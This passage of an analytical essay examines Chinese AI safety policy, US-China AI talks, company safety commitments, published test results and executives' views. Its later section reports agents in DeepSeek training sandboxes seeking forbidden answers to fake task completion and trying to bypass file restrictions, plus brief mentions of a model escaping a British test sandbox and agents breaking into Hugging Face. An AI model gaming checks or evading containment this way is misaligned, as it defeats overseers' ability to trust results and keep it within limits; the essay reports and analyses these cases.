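If the government relied on the scientists for diplomacy, we might expect them to appear in its talks with the United States. The two governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China called for a global framework and objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to a Chinese state radio report carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

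Politicians responsible for trade and finance led the new round of talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) discusses AI in only one sentence, at the end. Days later, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing welcomed the dialogue as an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

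The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News counts the September meeting as the first session and reports that He and Bessent chaired it. They agreed to set up a special channel for major AI incidents. The next session was due on 27 November, and the two countries were preparing for it through their existing trade talks. When a reporter asked in October whether senior officials would attend, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the question to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn. These accounts name no scientists. There is no public sign that Yao, Xue or CnAISDA took part, though Yao or Xue could have briefed the delegation privately.

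The agenda is nevertheless close to what the scientists had proposed. Bessent wanted the two sides to share good methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Xue had suggested in April that risks be monitored jointly, and the Venice signers wanted governments to report AI accidents to one another. These are also the obvious subjects for two rivals that want to avoid a crisis without giving away technology.

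Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. He thought technical staff might work from existing safety institutes. Running the channel would be a natural job for CnAISDA, but it would need employees first.

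Xi raised human control again when he met President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, saying the two countries should cooperate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. The article also quotes Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. For now, the governments have agreed on much less than the scientists wanted.

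### Beijing's suspicion of American warnings

Chinese state media have been far less friendly to warnings from American companies. In September 2026, when the head of Anthropic called for slower AI development, the state-run *Global Times* dismissed such calls as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. Americans led in AI and a slowdown could help them stay ahead, so a Chinese editor could reject the proposal without thinking the danger was imaginary.

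That same month the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. He was worried about Anthropic's Mythos and a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 built for cybersecurity. He feared an adversary using foreign AI that works as intended, which is a different problem from loss of control. That threat is a reason for stronger defences and more Chinese technology, but only sometimes for cooperation.

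Beijing also objects to rules or alliances that leave it out. When a reporter asked in November about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, Mao replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles around it, China News Service reported. Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zeng avoid most of this suspicion because they ask for agreements that would include China as an equal.

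### Who influenced whom?

Singer and colleagues describe Yao, Xue and Fu as policy entrepreneurs, people who use their expertise and connections to get a government to adopt an idea. In their account, a group of concerned experts took ideas from international discussions of AI safety, adapted them to China's priorities, and used the spread of safety institutes after Bletchley to win official support. The order of events and the role of Xue's and Yao's institutes in the Paris launch are consistent with this account.

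The study draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media and Party documents, so it goes well beyond published speeches. But people who help build an institution may exaggerate their role when interviewed. Oliver Guest, who co-wrote the study, had also written advice with Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum on running AI dialogues, and may have been inclined to see such dialogues as effective.

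Singer and colleagues accept much of a more cynical account, since they think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. The Paris launch, the English-only website and the lack of any testing role support this. A government worried mainly about dangerous models at home would have had more use for a laboratory. But diplomacy explains the frameworks and the guidelines for agents less well, because those mainly concern developers in China.

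Officials may also have become worried without much help from the scientists. In July 2023, at the Security Council briefing where Zeng warned of extinction, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, compared uncontrolled AI to a "runaway wild horse" and said he wanted humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". This was three months before the Ditchley meeting and four months before Bletchley. A party so concerned with political control would need little persuasion, even from a Turing laureate, that an uncontrollable technology is undesirable. Recent incidents may also have persuaded officials, such as one in August 2026 when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the restrictions of a British government test environment.

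These explanations can all be partly true. Diplomats consult experts before they speak about AI, and an expert who is useful abroad gets more chances to persuade officials at home. The scientists' influence is easiest to see in CnAISDA, because they supplied its leaders, its address and much of the wording of its founding document. It is much harder to trace in Xi's speeches or the frameworks, because nobody outside the government knows who proposed which sentence.

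A policy that slowed China's AI industry would be better evidence of official concern than another speech. Beijing could, for example, make Chinese companies submit their most capable models to independent tests for catastrophic risks. Because Beijing badly wants to promote the industry, a wish to look responsible abroad would be a poor explanation for such a policy. Even then, showing that the scientists had brought it about would require records of who had argued for the tests.

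## How much of this concern is found inside Chinese AI companies?

Little of the professors' concern appears in what Chinese AI companies sign, publish or say in public. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is a partial exception, and its founder, Tang Jie, is a professor at Tsinghua. Most of its rivals have promised to test their models before release, but they rarely publish results, and their executives seldom mention catastrophe. It is much harder to know what they do and think in private.

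Eight companies matter most to this question. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax are young firms that mainly build AI models. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are large internet companies that also build models. Huawei makes telecoms equipment and is the main Chinese supplier of computing equipment for training advanced AI.

### Who has signed what?

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) notes that Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among them, though the organisers had approached others. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported a significant increase in Chinese signatories just before the Paris summit in February 2025.

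Signers promise to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess their models' risks and which severe risks they would consider intolerable. In extreme cases, they promise not to develop or release a model if they can't keep its risks below an intolerable level. These promises are close to what Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue had asked of developers in *Science*, but they are voluntary and each company sets its own limits.

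| Company | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments, December 2024 | Staff known to have signed an IDAIS statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Signed, May 2024 | Signed | Zhang Peng, Tang Jie |
| MiniMax | Signed by February 2025 | Signed | None known |
| ByteDance | Not reported | Signed, through a subsidiary | Li Hang |
| DeepSeek | Not reported | Signed | None known |
| Alibaba | Not reported | Signed | None known |
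| Tencent | Not reported | Signed | None known |
| Huawei | Not reported | Signed | None known |
| Moonshot | Not reported | Not among the first signers | None known |

Tang also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025. Among the initial signatories listed on its website, he is the only one from a Chinese company that develops large models. More than thirty work for Google, Anthropic or OpenAI, most of them as researchers or engineers. Some of this difference must be because Western organisations ran the campaign, and an engineer in Hangzhou may never have heard of it. Signing a foreign petition may also be riskier for a Chinese employee than for an American one.

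The Center for AI Safety also lists nobody from a Chinese model developer among the featured signers of its May 2023 extinction statement, although it lists the heads of leading Western laboratories. The closest is Alvin Wang Graylin, China president of HTC, a Taiwanese maker of phones and headsets. The full list of signers is much longer, so it may include less prominent employees of Chinese companies.

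Z.ai has the most signatures of any Chinese company, but it also has the clearest tie to the professors' university. Tang holds positions at both Z.ai and Tsinghua, where he could easily have heard the arguments from colleagues such as Yao. This makes it hard to treat Z.ai's signatures as a sign of concern spreading through the industry.

### What did seventeen companies promise?

Far more companies signed a domestic document, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Its seventeen original signers also included Baidu, 01.AI and Megvii.

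Each company promises to put a designated leader and a specialist team in charge of safety, and to test its models before releasing or updating them. The tests include *red-teaming*, in which specialists attack a model to find how it can fail. The companies also promise to protect their data and computers, to tell the public about their models' limitations and risks, and to research the safety of new kinds of AI. Only this last promise comes close to addressing loss of control. It mentions "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, listed after bias and discrimination.

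The signers say nothing explicit about extinction or weapons of mass destruction. They list industry, education, healthcare, finance and law as the fields in which large models most need testing. A company could therefore keep all its promises without checking whether its model would help someone make a pathogen.

Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because some of the language is identical. But the Chinese text omits the main demand from Seoul, that companies say which risks would make them stop. Its signers only have to define "realistic safety risk baselines". Singer suggests that such red lines may have seemed too restrictive while the government wanted AI to boost the economy.

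Nobody has a clear duty to check whether the companies comply. They accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the text names no inspector, sets no deadline and provides for no penalty. Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA imposes no binding safety requirements on developers. Even so, companies have some reason to take the text seriously, because the industry ministry guides the alliance behind it. An earlier pledge from the alliance became a foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so this one may also turn into regulation.

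*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article on events in the summer of 2025, reports that no Chinese signer had fulfilled the stricter Seoul commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. The domestic promises reappeared that July with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, and the article calls DeepSeek conspicuously absent. DeepSeek's absence may mean little, because the new text may have been a plan for further work rather than a pledge for companies to sign.

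### What do the companies publish about their tests?

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results on 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine were Baidu, StepFun and every company in the table except Huawei. SemiAnalysis could match a published result to only 31 models, and just nine of those results were available by launch day. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures.

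These figures depend heavily on how SemiAnalysis counted, which the Arabic news site Arab48 describes in more detail. Its researchers read model cards (short documents describing a model), release notes and technical reports. They counted numbers and substantive findings about harmful outputs, bypassed safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, but not general statements that the company had trained the model safely or evaluated it.

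They also did not count a main model's result as covering its other versions. A company that tested its best model thoroughly, published everything and then released nine smaller versions would have a result for only one release in ten. The nine companies name and count their versions differently, so SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank the companies. The count also includes 116 research models and goes back to 2021, when developers anywhere published few tests of this kind. Without a similar count for American companies, it can't show how far behind Chinese companies are.

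In another respect, the figure of 3.6 per cent is generous. A test of whether a model protects people's privacy or refuses rude requests would count, so at most 31 models have published results on catastrophic risk. The figure of nine is more worrying, because results published months after release come too late to help anyone decide whether a model is safe to release.

Companies may run many tests that they never publish. DeepSeek says in a public document on its models that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks and is developing internal systems to manage risk. Outsiders can't confirm this or tell which dangers the tests cover. Such a statement falls far short of the outside audits proposed in the *Science* paper.

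Some of the testing happens outside the companies. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks and an assessment of various Chinese and foreign models against it. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese evaluators had previously done little work on strategic deception, on AI that does research by itself, or on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The laboratory used Inspect, the British AI Safety Institute's testing software.

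Outsiders can do this without a company's help when its models are open-weight, as many Chinese models are. But they usually get the model only when everyone else does, which is too late to stop a dangerous release. Neither evaluator is neutral, since Concordia exists to promote AI safety and the Shanghai laboratory builds its own models.

### How do outsiders grade them?

The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies, including Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, relying mostly on public material but also on survey answers from five of the companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral did not reply to the survey, so Z.ai was one of the five that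 did.

Axios reports that existential safety was the weakest category across the industry in this edition, published in July. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), shows how weak it had been:

| Category, December 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, xAI, Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Existential safety | D for each | F for each |
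| Safety frameworks | C+ for each | D+ to F |

The three Chinese companies got poor grades, but so did two large American ones. xAI got an F for existential safety even though two of its co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, had signed the extinction statement in 2023. The main divide in these grades is between three Western companies and the rest, so factors specific to China can't fully explain the low ones.

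The institute has firm opinions about AI risk. It published the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, and Jaan Tallinn is a co-founder. It describes its goal as reducing large-scale risks, and it designed the index to put "reputational pressure" on companies. A company whose managers consider extinction far-fetched will do badly in a category about preventing it, however careful they are about fraud or privacy. Because the index relies on public material, companies that publish nothing also lose marks, even if they test thoroughly. But even the highest-ranked companies got low grades, which suggests that the institute isn't simply harsh on China.

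### What do executives say?

In September 2026, several heads of American AI companies called for a slowdown, and a reporter asked Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, what he thought. According to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, Xu said that American developers had so much computing power that perhaps only they knew how advanced their models were, and that they might see a type of risk that Chinese developers could not. He said Chinese companies might therefore need to speed up until they "could also feel the risks". He also wanted a balance between developing AI and managing its risks.

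Huawei's Xu Zhijun also considered China's progress relatively transparent because most of its models are open source, according to IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026), a Chinese report on the transcript Huawei later released. In *‘Speed up their pace’*, Stan (2026) reports that an Oxford researcher agreed with Xu's premise.

Xu may be right about what Chinese developers have experienced, but that experience is a poor reason to go faster. As Bengio, Yao and their co-authors argued in *Science*, preparation has to start before a danger appears. Huawei also sells the equipment that faster development requires, though Xu said the same day that the company couldn't make enough to meet demand in China.

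That same month, Jensen Huang, the head of the American chipmaker Nvidia, claimed that nobody in China talks about AI doom. Yao and Zeng do, though the claim is closer to the truth about company executives. Huang was arguing against new safety laws, and Nvidia gains when developers buy more chips.

DeepSeek's staff have said little in public. One senior researcher, Chen Deli, told a government-organised conference in Wuzhen in late 2025 that he was very positive about the technology but viewed "the impact it could have on society negatively". According to Gizmodo's *I view the impact it could have on society negatively*, the company had been almost silent since its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Xi Jinping that February. Chen's remark was unusually gloomy for someone at China's most famous AI start-up, but he was not necessarily referring to a catastrophe.

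In June 2026 the Beijing Academy of AI held a large conference in the city's Zhongguancun technology district. WIRED's report on it, *I Met With China’s Top AI Experts. They’re Freaking Out, Too*, mentions sessions on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own successors. *Świat czeka na katastrofę AI. Mówią o "momencie Czarnobyla"*, from the Polish site Spider's Web, retells more of the report. Most of the people named in this retelling are academics, and they worried less about machines rebelling than about criminals using AI for cyberattacks.

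An unnamed person at a leading Chinese AI company said that security concerns were the reason some of China's most advanced models were no longer open source. If so, at least one company is giving up something it values because of a danger, which is stronger evidence of concern than signing a statement. But companies also have a commercial reason to keep a good model closed, since customers then have to pay the developer for access and rivals can't copy it. "Security" could also refer to China's national security.

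Other people in the industry still argue, as Fu Ying did, that openness helps safety because defenders can adapt the models for their own use. After OpenAI's agents broke into the American model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, the site's staff used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate. They had found more tightly restricted American models less useful for the job, according to The Straits Times.

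### DeepSeek's "untrustworthy" agents

A technical paper gives a better view of what a Chinese company has seen than any of these remarks. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the system that DeepSeek uses to train and test AI agents. It lists more than a hundred authors, including some from Tsinghua, with Liang last.

DeepSeek trains an agent by giving it a task, such as repairing a program, and rewarding it if the result passes a check. The agent works inside a *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment meant to keep its mistakes from doing harm outside. A single unit of DeepSeek's system runs about three million sandboxes on a typical day, so the engineers see a lot of odd behaviour.

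They list seven properties of this work that shaped the design. One is "Agent execution is untrustworthy", and others include sudden bursts of demand and the need to pack many sandboxes onto one machine. In context, "untrustworthy" is mainly an engineer's warning that an agent may damage files, use up resources or disturb other tasks. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a column first published by Bloomberg, says the paper "bluntly warns" about agents, which makes the passage sound more like a public alarm than it is.

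Huang and colleagues report that agents looked inside and outside the sandbox for answers they were not supposed to have, so that a task could appear complete when the agent had not solved it. When the engineers restricted access to some files, one agent tried to get round the restriction and brought down part of the storage system. In other cases, agents crashed machines through ordinary mistakes.

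Yao, Zhang and Xue had warned in *Science* about this pursuit of the score. The engineers call it reward hacking and cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as the Peking University group did in 2021. People at DeepSeek evidently know at least some of the Western research on AI safety.

They also admit that their access controls address only part of the problem and give no general protection against destructive behaviour. But they treat such behaviour as a threat to training quality and the stability of their computers. An engineer can want to stop agents from cheating simply because cheating makes the model worse. Liang's place as last author is also weak evidence of his views, since research groups often list their head last.

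The paper weakens Xu's argument. DeepSeek's engineers have already seen agents evade restrictions, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a British test sandbox in August 2026. These incidents are far from catastrophic, but Chinese developers are already encountering early signs of catastrophic risk at their current pace.

### Why do the companies say and do less than the professors?

Chinese executives have had stronger models than the heads of the leading Western laboratories had when they signed the extinction statement, but have mostly not given a similar warning. This counts against *weaker models*, the explanation closest to Xu's. In May 2023, when the statement was signed, OpenAI's best model was GPT-4. By January 2025, Singer reports, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was beating the later GPT-4o on a range of tests, and DeepSeek and Moonshot had models that competed with OpenAI's o1.

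Being behind could still make Chinese companies calmer at every level of capability until they catch up. A company that trails the leaders by several months can see that they released a similar model and no disaster followed, which is reassurance the leaders didn't have. This would also explain why Xu talks about risks that only the Americans can see.

*Competition* is at most a partial explanation for why Chinese AI companies publish less about safety than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which also compete fiercely. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to Bloomberg's column, and a company that spends an extra month on tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Computing power is also scarce enough that developers may be unwilling to use much of it on safety. But Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance could easily afford a team to test for dangerous capabilities. Competition is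 also a poor explanation for executives' silence, since signing a one-sentence statement about extinction would hardly put their companies at a disadvantage.

The third explanation is that *Chinese rules direct companies' safety work towards controlling content*. Companies must test consumer products before launch, and *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Brian Tse of Concordia AI, describes this duty as stronger than any American requirement. A company may therefore have a large safety team that spends most of its time stopping a chatbot from saying things the Party forbids. Because the law requires this work, the team's managers can feel they have dealt with safety. They also have little reason to publish their results when they only have to report them to a regulator.

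This seems to me the best explanation for what the companies do, because it fits both their safety work and the lack of published results on catastrophic risk. It fits their public statements less well. A law that makes companies filter chatbots doesn't stop executives from publicly expressing concern about loss of control, especially now that Xi has mentioned it himself.

The lack of a community worried about AI may explain more of that silence. Western laboratories employ many people who were worried about AI before they joined, including Anthropic's founders. Some came from effective altruism and rationalism, and they could press their managers from inside. Chinese laboratories recruit heavily from universities like Tsinghua and Peking, where few students in the 2024 survey saw AI as a threat to the human race. Liang came to AI from running a hedge fund.

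The wider public is optimistic too. *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* in The New York Times cites a KPMG survey in which 69 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. An employee who raised the danger of extinction at work might find few sympathetic colleagues. But xAI and Meta, which received F grades, have little to show on existential safety even though they operate in the country where these communities are strongest, so worried staff also need some power over what their company does.

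The last possibility is that *people are worried but keep quiet*. Company staff may have more reason than a Turing laureate with a letter from Xi to show the political caution that Logogram describes, and the person who spoke to WIRED about closed models did so anonymously. Xu's answer is hard to interpret for the same reason. The reporter had asked him about an American call to slow down, which some Chinese researchers and commentators distrust as much as the state media do, according to VTC News' *Huawei*. As chairman of a company under American sanctions, Xu could hardly have agreed with the call in public, whatever he believed.

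Foreign observers may also miss concern that companies express in unfamiliar words. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom the Bloomberg column cites, argues that many Westerners underestimate how far Chinese work on self-improving AI has progressed, partly because the researchers describe it in different terms. The same could be true of safety. For example, someone searching DeepSeek's publications for "existential risk" would probably miss a paper about storage and sandboxes.

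### What would tell these explanations apart?

An anonymous survey of engineers at Chinese companies would help most, ideally one that also asked staff at American companies the same questions. If many Chinese engineers privately expected loss of control, fear of speaking out would be a good explanation for their silence. If few did, a more likely explanation would be the lack of a community or the calm that comes from following others. Such a survey would be hard to run, because employees would need to trust that neither their managers nor the government could identify them.

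China is drafting a compulsory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which will provide a more practical way to judge what motivates companies. If they start testing for loss of control only once the standard requires it, and do no more than it requires, the state's rules are probably driving their safety work. A company that went well beyond the standard would need another reason, such as worried staff or foreign customers who ask for evidence of safety.

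If Xu is right, the first warnings from companies should come from the Chinese developer with the most capable model, soon after it catches up with the Americans. If they come from companies whose founders or researchers have ties to Yao's and Xue's circle, as Tang does, personal contact probably matters more than capability. A warning from Z.ai would be hard to interpret, because the company has both a strong model and a founder from Tsinghua. DeepSeek is a better test, because it builds strong models and none of its staff is known to have signed anything with the professors.

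Decisions that go against a company's commercial interests would reveal more about its private concern than speeches do. A company might delay a model because it failed a safety test, or withhold the weights of a model with a dangerous ability while continuing to release equally profitable models without it. The second case would be especially informative because profit could not easily explain the difference.
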